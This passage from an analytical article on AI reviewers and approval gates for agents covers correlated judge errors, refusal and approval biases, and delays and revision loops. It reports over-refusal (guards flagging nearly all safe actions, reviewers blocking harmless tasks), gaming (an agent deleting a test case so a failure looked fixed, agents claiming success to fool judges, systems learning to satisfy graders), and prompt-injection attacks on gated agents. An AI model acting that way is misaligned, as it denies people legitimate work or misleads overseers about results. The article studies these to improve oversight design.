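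The number is also a poor guide to unanimous approval. Suppose nine reviewers each miss 20% of harmful actions, and they share a single judgement with probability 0.39 and otherwise judge independently. All nine would miss 7.8% of harmful actions, whereas 2.18 independent gates would miss about 3%. An overall φ mixes the two kinds of error. In the thousand-action example, one reviewer makes 49 false alarms and 4 misses, so φ would mainly reflect the false alarms. A designer should calculate φ separately for harmful and acceptable actions.

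### Different providers, similar mistakes

Choosing reviewers from different companies does not guarantee independence. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, not much above the average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.93.

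The pattern also holds in a much larger collection of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

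These percentages do not carry over directly to approval gates. A gate has only two possible verdicts, so two reviewers that are both wrong about an action always give the same one. The danger is that both are wrong about the same action, which Kim and colleagues' main measure does not capture. Some wrong answers to a multiple-choice question are also more tempting than others, so even people would pick the same one more often than if they chose at random.

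When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company. At an approval gate, most harmful proposals are ones the proposer failed to recognise as harmful. A reviewer with the same base model and the same information is likely to miss many of them too, so its miss rate on that model's proposals may be higher than a general test suggests.

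In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that this leniency extends beyond a judge's own family. They compared nine judges' verdicts on models' free-text answers with those models' scores on the same questions in multiple-choice form. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes had grown more alike as the models became more capable.

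Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Both kinds graded essays, chatbot replies and other material that humans had also graded. On one decision model's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong grade 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

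The judges' shared mistakes limited what a cascade could achieve. Rao and Callison-Burch let a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen to fit the human grades, the cascades were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. They mainly saved money. However, one of the decision models is an adapted language model, and many of the grades are subjective. If human raters are more generous than every AI judge, the judges will all seem to make the same mistakes.

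Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) had eight models decide which research papers belonged in a literature review. The models' agreement with one another was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the human decisions was only 0.365 on a different scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

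### What makes a reviewer more independent

Adding a different model can still work better than adding a second copy of the same one. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, and two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many as the mixed pair, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gain may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different models. In Mahmud's test, a majority of three models from different providers was right 97.4% of the time, the same as the best single model.

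Changing what a copy sees has so far made less difference. In Song's data, reviewing in a fresh session raised the combined score for both kinds of error from 27.1% to 28.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The fresh reviewer also found largely the same errors as one that had the whole conversation. A second review in the same conversation scored lower, at 21.7%. When Song hid the original requirements from reviewers that were different models, the two weaker ones improved by two or three points and the strongest did not improve. Giving a reviewer evidence that the others lack, such as the result of a database lookup, seems a more promising way to catch a shared mistake, but none of these reviewers received any.

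The best evidence that checks at an approval gate can fail independently comes from pairing a language model with simple rules. Yang tested a set of 174 text patterns that block or flag commands without using a language model. The patterns missed 13.4% of the actions that needed blocking, while one of the language models missed 10.5%. Both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. A language model can miss a dangerous command because the context makes it seem reasonable. Patterns ignore context, but they miss commands that their author did not foresee.

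Yang also formed every panel of three from four language-model reviewers and counted the harmful actions that a further gate would catch after the panel had missed them. When a referral to a person counted as a miss, the rules caught 86 such actions over the four panels and a fourth language model caught 22. When a referral counted as a catch, the totals fell to 31 and 21, and most of the rules' 31 came from a single panel. An extension to the rules cut their own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the panels had missed. A reviewer's accuracy when working alone is thus a poor guide to what it will add to a panel.

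The rules had some advantages in this test. Their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after seeing another, and nobody was trying to evade them. On the third collection, which came from a different field, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions. An attacker who knew the rules' patterns could also write a command that matched none of them.

Executable tests can also break a false consensus, because the result depends on what the code does, not on how plausible it looks. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, some explicitly told to find fault, unanimously endorsed a report of a nonexistent security flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. The paper credits a single empirical test, not better adversarial instructions, with exposing its most instructive failure. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often tests help. Tests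 that a model writes can also reflect its misunderstandings. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* found that wrong tests recurred on the same problems, so generating several sets did not solve this. A test based on the specification, or written by someone who has not seen the code, should be safer.

People seem to share fewer errors than models do. Based on the 100 human answers to each of Kohli's items, a panel of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the nine models. That estimate treats people as interchangeable strangers who answer separately, so colleagues with the same training may be less independent. People and models may also correct each other. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which human–model teams reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model alone.

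Even an inattentive person can catch more of a model's misses than several extra copies of the model would, provided that the person's errors are independent of the model's. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Adding one such tester after the single reviewer in the thousand-action example would cut misses from 20% to about 17%, while adding two more copies of the reviewer with *s* = 0.9 would cut them to 18%.

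## Why individual reviewers lean towards refusal or approval

Two reviewers that are equally good at telling harmful actions from acceptable ones can still block very different shares of actions, because one refuses at a lower probability of harm. If allowing a harmful action is ten times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, a reviewer should block any action with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being harmful. By that standard, a reviewer that starts blocking at 2% leans towards refusal, and one that starts at 40% leans towards approval.

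### Preferring things as they are

Status-quo bias is the tendency to favour an option because it is the current one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, demonstrated it by giving people hypothetical decisions. One asked them to imagine they had inherited a large sum and to choose among several investments. Some read a neutral version, and others read that much of the money was already in one of the investments. Across the experiments, people chose an option more often when the question presented it as the current one. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the scenarios with two groups of just over 300 Americans each and found strong support for the bias in three.

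Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Anyone who cared only about survival would accept a vaccine that killed 9 in 10,000, but the highest death rate most people would accept was well below that. *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (Connolly and Reb) disputes whether such studies show a general preference for inaction.

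Omission bias and status-quo bias usually favour the same choice, since doing nothing usually leaves things as they are. *CogBias* (2026) says a 1992 study by Ritov and Baron separated them experimentally. The difference matters for gate design because omission bias would make a reviewer strict at an approval gate, where doing nothing blocks the action, and lenient in a veto system, where doing nothing lets it through. Status-quo bias would make the reviewer strict in both.

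People can also have good reasons to keep what they have. A new store schedule takes time to learn and may clash with something nobody wrote down, while the old one has worked for a year. A reviewer that blocks the change for these reasons may be right.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to tell such reasons from bias. Suppose a company's support agent may give refunds of up to $50, and a reviewer objects to raising the limit to $100. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether lowering it to $25 would be an improvement. If the reviewer thinks that would be worse too, it should explain why $50 is the best limit. It may have a good answer, for example that the company tried other limits first. If it has no answer, status-quo bias is a likely explanation for its objection.

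Jacob Nebel objects in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that favouring what exists can be rational. People may value a particular old building for itself and not want to swap it for a slightly better one. This is a reasonable argument for preserving old buildings, but it gives little reason to keep an existing refund limit.

### Who gets the blame

A reviewer with neither bias may still lean towards refusal if other people punish her only for approving harmful actions. When she approves one, there are victims and a record of her approval, but often nobody learns that an action she blocked would have gone well.

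Suppose approving a harmful action is ten times as bad for a company as blocking a harmless one, and the company blames its reviewer for 90% of the harmful actions she approves but only 5% of the harmless ones she blocks. For her, approving a harmful action is 180 times as bad, because she is also 18 times as likely to be blamed for it. She protects herself best by blocking anything with more than a 1 in 181 chance (0.55%) of being harmful.

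The standard example is drug approval by the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Patients injured by an approved drug can sue or testify before Congress. Patients who die because the FDA did not approve a drug sooner usually never learn that it would have saved them, and neither do their families.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this hidden cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). A 1962 American law had required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and Peltzman attributed the fall to the law. He estimated that the law hurt consumers, on balance, as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases would have. But the number of new drugs also fell in Britain in the 1960s, though by less, so the law may have caused only part of the American decline.

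Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, attributes the FDA's caution to its need to protect its reputation. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the agency's power depends on the confidence of doctors, patients, companies and Congress. Withdrawing a dangerous drug makes the agency's mistake public, whereas it can still approve a delayed drug later. If he is right, the FDA should also move faster when these groups notice delay. In a 2002 study of 450 drugs, Carpenter found that the agency approved drugs more quickly for diseases that had more press coverage or richer patient organisations.

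Defenders of strict review point to the harm it prevents. In the early 1960s, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide without better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad but in very few in the United States. Kelsey was applying an older law that required proof of safety, so the case supports safety review more than it supports the 1962 requirement that Peltzman criticised.

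Strict review also sustains trust. Doctors can prescribe a new drug without checking the evidence themselves because they trust the FDA to have done so. A more lenient agency might approve more drugs but lose that trust, leaving fewer doctors willing to use them.

Incentives can also favour approval. A Claude Code user who refuses a permission prompt delays her own work immediately, while harm from approving it is unlikely and may fall on someone else. That may be one reason users approve nearly all of these prompts.

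### Language models that prefer inaction

Some language models also lean towards inaction, although AI reviewers have no careers to protect. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). In the 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models favoured inaction more than people did.

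The other nine set self-interest against the common good. For example, someone who hates a job that helps many people must decide whether to leave. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

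Cheung and colleagues then varied the wording of the questions in two more experiments, with 474 and 491 people. For everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, they asked both about doing something and about not doing it. The average difference between "yes" and "no" answers was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models, which tended to answer "no" to both questions. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named GPT-4o as an exception.

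A reviewer's bias towards answering "no" could lead it to wrongly block actions or wrongly approve them, depending on the question. "No" blocks an action if the prompt asks whether it is acceptable, but lets it through if the prompt asks whether it is harmful.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested omission bias in eight models with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. The pair of answers shows whether a model cares about the outcome or about who acts:

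| Have the friend kill the deer? | Stop the friend from killing it? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistently prefers that the deer die |
| No | Yes | Consistently prefers that the deer live |
| No | No | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias |

The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 55% for Gemma 3 12B to 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini was still biased, because it answered "yes" to both questions in 22.7% of pairs. In all three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model had less omission bias. The smaller Llama model showed it in 49% of pairs and the larger one in 11%.

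Lee and colleagues chose these 218 dilemmas because a model gave conflicting answers to them when playing philosophers of five different schools. On average, the eight models showed omission bias in about 30% of the chosen pairs and in about 17% of pairs drawn at random from the full pool. The results confirm that the bias exists in other models, but ordinary approval decisions may trigger it less often.

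The bias towards "no" has several parts. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty dilemmas to ten recent models while varying the question, the order of the options and their labels. On a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with its reasoning mode off. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the option printed last, which was also "no" in that version, accounted for the other −0.21. When Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B and balanced their order, Sonnet showed no clear preference for rejecting.

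GPT-5.6 Luna's preference for the affirmative answer showed up only when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no". It scored −0.08 on the same test with "yes" and "no", which is almost unbiased, but with neutral labels it preferred the affirmative answer by 0.42, whichever label that answer had and wherever it appeared. If this carries over to a gate, Luna would be too ready to agree that an action is acceptable when asked whether it is acceptable, and that it is harmful when asked whether it is harmful.

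These results weaken the claim that language models simply prefer to refuse. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had already found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. The omission bias in Lee and colleagues' results may also be partly a preference for the word "no", since a model that always answered "no" would show this bias in every pair.

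### Language models that approve too readily

Most language models lean towards approval when they judge finished work. The 14 reviewers of programming feedback in Jain and colleagues' panel are one example, and more recent tests have found the same with other kinds of work. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell if code has reproduced or edited a chart correctly. One judge, LLaVA-Critic-R1, rejected only 1.9% of the correct reproductions but missed 90.6% of the faulty ones.

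*OSReward* (2026) tests judges of computer-using agents. Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all judges, and about two to one among the strongest. These ratios depend partly on how many failed runs the test contains, but most judges also had a higher error rate on failed runs than on successful ones. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, leaned towards rejection.

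A high miss rate can result from a lean or from poor judgement. LLaVA-Critic-R1 had both problems, since it approved 98.1% of the correct charts and 90.6% of the faulty ones. *Judging the Judges* (2024) separates the two with a simple model, in which a judge gives the right verdict with one probability and otherwise guesses, calling the answer correct with a second probability. For two models that are now old, the estimates imply these error rates:

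| Judge | Right without guessing | Guesses "correct" | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 66% | 99% | 34% | 0.3% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 68% | 19% | 6% | 26% |

The two judges were about equally able, but one passed almost everything it was unsure of and the other rejected most of it.

### What could cause each lean

Researchers have tested some of the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Lean | Evidence |
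|---|---|---|
| Training a model as a chatbot | Inaction and "no" | Tested on versions of one model |
| Wording and order of the answers | Either | Tested on ten models |
| Detailed instructions to check the work | Refusal | Tested on five models |
| The agent's own account of its work | Approval | Judges relied on it more than on screenshots |
| Heavy training penalties for harmful answers | Refusal | Not tested separately |
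| Missing context | Either | Effect on the lean not tested |

Cheung and colleagues' last experiment compared three differently trained versions of Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The version trained as a chatbot had strong omission and "no" biases. The version without this training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases come from chatbot training in particular, at least in Llama.

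The experiment does not show which part of that training was responsible. People who rate a model's answers during training may punish harmful advice severely and hardly notice needless caution, giving the model the same incentives as an FDA official. They may also reward agreeable answers, which could make a model too ready to approve. Both explanations are plausible, but Cheung and colleagues did not test them separately.

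A prompt can bias a reviewer without any change in its training. Jin and Chen compared three ways of prompting five models to review code and found that more elaborate prompts could lead the models to reject more correct programs. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the prompt's sentence about untested cases had a similar effect. A reviewer told to find faults may report some that do not exist.

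Other information in the prompt can make a reviewer more lenient. In *OSReward*, judges often missed a failed run if the agent ended by claiming success. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that verifiers became more lenient when their context included an earlier audit and repair. In *Context Over Content* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-72B called 38.7% of incorrect responses unsafe under a neutral prompt, and the share was about six percentage points lower when the context concerned retraining.

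Missing information may make a reviewer more likely to refuse. Ritov and Baron found that people were even more reluctant to vaccinate when only a certain group of children was at risk from the vaccine and no test could identify them, although the overall risk was the same. An AI reviewer that cannot find out who owns a job might refuse to let an agent cancel it. Anthropic's experiment with extra context for auto mode doesn't settle this, because the company reported only misses.

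Lee and colleagues also tested ways to reduce omission bias in models. The bias fell on average when models reasoned step by step before answering, or first stated the moral principle that applied. It rose when models gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, and when they imagined the situation with the default reversed. The two methods that reduced omission bias also made models answer "yes" to both questions more often, so they replaced some of the omission bias with action bias.

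### Measuring the lean for each task

A reviewer's lean on one task does not reliably predict its lean on another. GPT-4o rejected most of the correct programs in one of Jin and Chen's tests, but it rejected at most 16.2% of the valid comments on programs when it was a reviewer in Jain and colleagues' study. The lean can also shift within a single task, as it did when Hu and Qu's reviewers read opinions attributed to invented peers.

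A company that tests a reviewer on past actions from the same task can also ask about each action twice, once whether it should go ahead and once whether the system should stop it. If the reviewer gives the same answer both times, the wording is affecting the verdict.

Another option is to avoid fixed answers. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, and they agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had classified. This method removes the effect of answer words and labels, but it doesn't correct a reviewer that is too cautious for other reasons.

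If a company knows a reviewer's error rates, it can correct its estimate of how much of the work is acceptable. Suppose a reviewer approves 96% of acceptable actions and 75% of harmful ones, and it approves 94% of a new batch. If *g* is the acceptable share of the batch, then

0.96*g* + 0.75(1 − *g*) = 0.94,

so *g* is about 90%. The estimate is fragile, because if the reviewer had approved 93% of the batch, *g* would be about 86%.

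Jain and colleagues applied this kind of correction to all 14 of their reviewers together, using feedback that experts had already labelled. The largest error in their estimates was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. The correction improves the estimate for a whole batch but doesn't identify which approvals were wrong. It also assumes that a reviewer's error rates don't depend on which model produced the work, but Goel and colleagues found that judges are more lenient towards models whose mistakes resemble their own.

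## Refusals, delays and stalled tasks in AI pipelines with added reviewers

To find out whether added reviewers cause inaction, researchers have to run the same pipeline with and without them and count the completed tasks. Reviewers' error rates are not a substitute for this count, because an agent that is wrongly blocked may still complete its task another way, and a correct approval that takes two hours may come too late.

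### The same agents with and without a gate

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a gate that checks each tool call (an agent's request to read data or take an action) against formal rules, without using a language model. Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters worked as customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Each model attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: without the gate, with a gate whose refusal messages stated only that the call had not been carried out, and with a gate whose messages also named the broken rule and suggested a remedy.

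| | No gate | Gate, no reasons | Gate with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls that changed data | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls blocked | none | 983 | 719 |

When the gate gave no reasons, agents completed about 53 fewer of the 1,390 tasks than they did without a gate. The gate prevented the kind of forbidden change that ungated agents had made in 28 tasks. When it gave reasons, agents completed about 25 fewer tasks than they did without a gate, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two versions of the gate could also be due to chance.

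The gate blocked far more calls than the 33 that did damage when there was no gate. Many were repeats of a call it had just blocked. Of the 1,702 blocked calls in the two gated conditions, 551 were malformed or tried to use tools the agent did not have, so they would probably have failed anyway. Another 164 were blocked only under two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 72 ran into faults in the connecting software. So some of the blocks were probably false alarms, but the paper gives no overall false-alarm rate.

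The loss was much larger in a second test, where attackers tried to hijack the agents with malicious instructions. The gate let agents read a customer's records but not change anything. This cut the success rate of attacks placed directly in the agent's prompt from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the completion rate for legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Completion stayed at about 75% for the phone company, whose tasks rarely required changes.

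This inaction came from the gate's permissions. Even a reviewer with perfect judgement would have blocked the same legitimate changes if it had the same permissions, just as a veto player blocks every proposal when it prefers the status quo to all of them.

### Adding a model judge to a rule engine

In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) tested what happens when a language model reviews the actions that a set of rules has not blocked. The rules can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or refer it to a person. A block by the rules is final. Otherwise the model, DeepSeek-V3, gives its own verdict and the system follows the more severe of the two. This is a reject cascade, so neither reviewer can overturn the other's false alarm.

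| Test | Reviewer | Misses | False alarms | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, 300 actions | Rules | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.7 ms |
| Internal, 300 actions | Rules and model | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1,461 ms |
| Independent, 630 actions | Rules | 6.4% | 2.1% | 2.0 ms |
| Independent, 630 actions | Rules and model | 0.3% | 4.8% | 8.6 ms |

The median delay on the independent test is short because the rules blocked about half of the actions without calling the model. Calls to the model took about 1.6 seconds on average.

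The model caught 6 more dangerous actions on the internal test and flagged 9 more safe ones. On the independent test, it caught 21 more dangerous actions and flagged 5 more safe ones. These results are close to what the multiplication rule for independent reviewers predicts. DeepSeek-V3 alone had false-alarm rates of 7.5% and 3.2% on the two tests. If its errors were independent of the rules' errors, the combined rates would be 9.6% and 5.2%, slightly above the actual 9.0% and 4.8%.

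Yang's false-alarm rate includes safe actions that received only a warning and still went ahead, as well as those the system stopped. It leaves out actions that deserved a warning but should have gone ahead, and Yang's accuracy figures show that the model stopped many of these. On the internal test, the combined system gave 21 fewer correct verdicts than the rules alone. False alarms explain only 9 of them, so at least 12 of the 38 actions that deserved a warning must have received a harsher verdict, which stopped them. By the same calculation, the model stopped at least 26 of 98 such actions on the independent test.

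Yang instead attributes the lower accuracy to safe actions outnumbering dangerous ones. But the internal test had almost equal numbers of each, and the independent test had more dangerous actions (344) than safe ones (188).

Real work contains far fewer dangerous actions than these tests. In the thousand-action example, where 2% of actions are harmful, the internal error rates would mean about 71 extra false alarms for each extra harmful action caught, compared with about 21 at the independent rates. Adding the model would still make sense for a production database, but probably not for a developer's routine commands.

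Some of the false alarms seem avoidable. The model often flagged routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, because it lacked information about the project's policies or which server was which. In a pilot, Yang used the model only when the rules had triggered a warning or a referral to a person. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and caused about 30% of the increase in false alarms.

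The rules may also score higher here than they would on new work, because Yang added rules after seeing which actions the earlier ones had missed in the independent test. Both tests cover only single actions, so they cannot show how many tasks the extra blocks would have stopped.

### Over-refusal by agents

Researchers first measured over-refusal in chatbots. XSTest and OR-Bench, for example, give a model harmless prompts and check whether it refuses them. *AgentBoundary* (2026) points out that these benchmarks do not measure whether an agent uses its tools as it is allowed to. A system could answer every harmless question and still block a harmless database change.

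Guards designed for chat can also fail when they review actions. Yang adapted NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for controlling conversations, to judge agent actions. It flagged 96.2% of the safe actions on the internal test and 98.4% on the independent one. With a different prompt, the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, flagged only 7.5% and 3.2%, so most of the over-refusal came from how the guard used the model.

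Some reviewers refuse tasks that resemble attacks. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tested a reviewer built on GPT-4o, an old model, meant to protect agents from malicious tool descriptions. The reviewer stopped an agent from summarising an article that a colleague had posted and sending the summary to another colleague, and from finding and deleting the largest file on a drive. The paper suggests that the reviewer misclassified such tasks as attacks like forwarding every email to an outsider. A drive's owner may well want the largest file deleted, but a reviewer cannot tell this from the command alone.

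These individual failures do not show how often current agents refuse acceptable work. Sankar and colleagues' comparison of results with and without checks is better evidence on that question, although they used fairly small models, and the checks were rules instead of a model reviewer.

### Waiting for a reviewer

A reviewer can also slow work down without refusing any of it. Suppose a person takes 6 minutes on average to review a case. If cases arrive at irregular intervals, some will arrive while she is busy and have to wait.

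Write *μ* for the number of cases she can review per hour, *λ* for the number that arrive and *L* for the average number waiting or under review. A new case finds *L* cases ahead of it on average. Those cases and the new one take 1/*μ* hours each, so the average time until its verdict is *W* = (*L* + 1)/*μ*. The average number in the system is also the arrival rate multiplied by the time each case spends there, so *L* = *λW*. Combining the two gives

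*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*).

This is the standard result for a queue with one server. It assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

| Cases arriving per hour | Average time until the verdict | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 6 | 15 minutes | 1.5 |
| 7 | 20 minutes | 2.3 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
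| 9 | 60 minutes | 9 |

From the first row to the last, the number of cases rises by 80% and the delay grows fivefold. At 10 cases an hour, the queue grows without limit unless a case arrives exactly every 6 minutes and every review takes exactly 6 minutes. At lower rates, more uniform reviews shorten the average delay even if arrivals stay irregular. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, the average delay at 9 cases an hour would be 33 minutes.

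Rejections add to the queue when the work comes back for another review. Suppose 7 new cases arrive each hour and the reviewer returns 20% of the cases she reviews for revision. She then has 8.75 cases an hour to review, and each review takes 48 minutes, including the wait. The average case needs 1.25 reviews, so it spends an hour with the reviewer, excluding revision time, instead of the 20 minutes it would spend if she returned nothing. If she returned 30%, she would have 10 cases an hour to review and the queue would never reach a stable length. A higher false-alarm rate can therefore delay even the cases she approves the first time.

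An AI reviewer need not have a queue, because a company can run more copies of it when work piles up. Its delays come mainly from the time each review takes. The median review in Yang's internal test took 1.46 seconds, so reviewing 200 actions at that speed would add about five minutes to a task. Queues are more likely where an AI pipeline hands its work to a person.

### A company that doubled its code changes

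In June 2025, a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper compares developers who adopted AI at different times and attributes an increase of about 1.5 times to AI.

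The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle, and the company's review process changed:

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
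| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By the queue formula, if a reviewer handles 10 cases an hour, doubling the arrivals from 4.5 to 9 an hour raises the average delay from 11 minutes to an hour. The company avoided much of this delay by having people examine less of the code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically, a form of bypass.

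After the company set its target, changes labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision. The label itself may not explain the difference, because AI-written changes may have been harder to review for reasons other than size.

More work did get through, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and his colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and outages. The study covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets, so others may not be able to double their output. Overloaded reviewers approved more changes without comment and left others to software, which goes against a simple prediction of inaction.

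Human review also tends to be less common for AI-written code in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, while the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted changes by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it.

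### Revision loops

When a reviewer sends work back, the proposer may revise it without ever satisfying the reviewer. In *AstroReview* (2025), a system in which AI models review and improve applications for telescope time, the revising model sometimes made only superficial edits, and the reviewing model then repeated its comments. The system now stops when a new draft is nearly identical to the last one and the score has stopped changing, or after three rounds.

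A limit on review rounds ends the loop but may leave acceptable work unfinished. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound drafts and the pipeline allows three attempts. If the reviewer's errors are independent between attempts, one sound draft in 8,000 will fail all three. If it repeats the same mistake every time, one in 20 will. One in 20 is probably closer when the draft barely changes, because the models in Mahmud's test usually repeated their verdicts on the same hardware design.

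Some stopping rules make loops more likely. Under the rule in *Adversarial Review* (2026), work passes only if a reviewer finds no flaws on its first reading and a critic immediately agrees. Otherwise, it goes back for editing and a new review. A false alarm from either the reviewer or the critic is therefore enough to send sound work back, and an unnecessary edit can introduce a real flaw.

Other loops continue after the work is good enough. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes pairs of models that always run for a fixed number of rounds, although easy questions need only one or two. It proposes stopping once successive answers mean nearly the same thing. This saves time and money, but two similar answers may both be wrong.

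There is little evidence on how often loops fail to converge. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), agents tried to repair automated software tests, and 3 of 10 groups of test scenarios never converged during the study. One group produced 113 failure reports in a row, each after 16 retries, without a single test that could run. In another, a scenario kept failing until a test case was deleted, which made it appear fixed. The agents' only feedback came from rerunning the tests, so the failure rate does not measure disagreement with a reviewer, and the sample is small.

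Sankar and colleagues provide more direct evidence on repeated rejections. When their gate gave no reasons, the 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. When the gate gave reasons, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all five models, the share of blocked actions that agents carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% without reasons to 9.1% with them. Some of the other blocked actions should never have happened, so an action that stayed blocked was not necessarily a stalled task.

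A revision loop can also end in approval without solving the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that revises an AI agent's instructions up to three times after a rejection and restores the last working version if the revisions fail. The paper warns that repeated feedback can teach the system to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. In that case, the number of approved revisions would overstate progress.

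### When a reviewer helps finish the work

A reviewer can raise the number of completed tasks by catching a mistake while the agent can still correct it. Let *P* be the share of tasks that the agent completes alone. Let *r* be the share of its failures that review turns into successes, and *l* the share of its successes that review turns into failures. Review increases completion if

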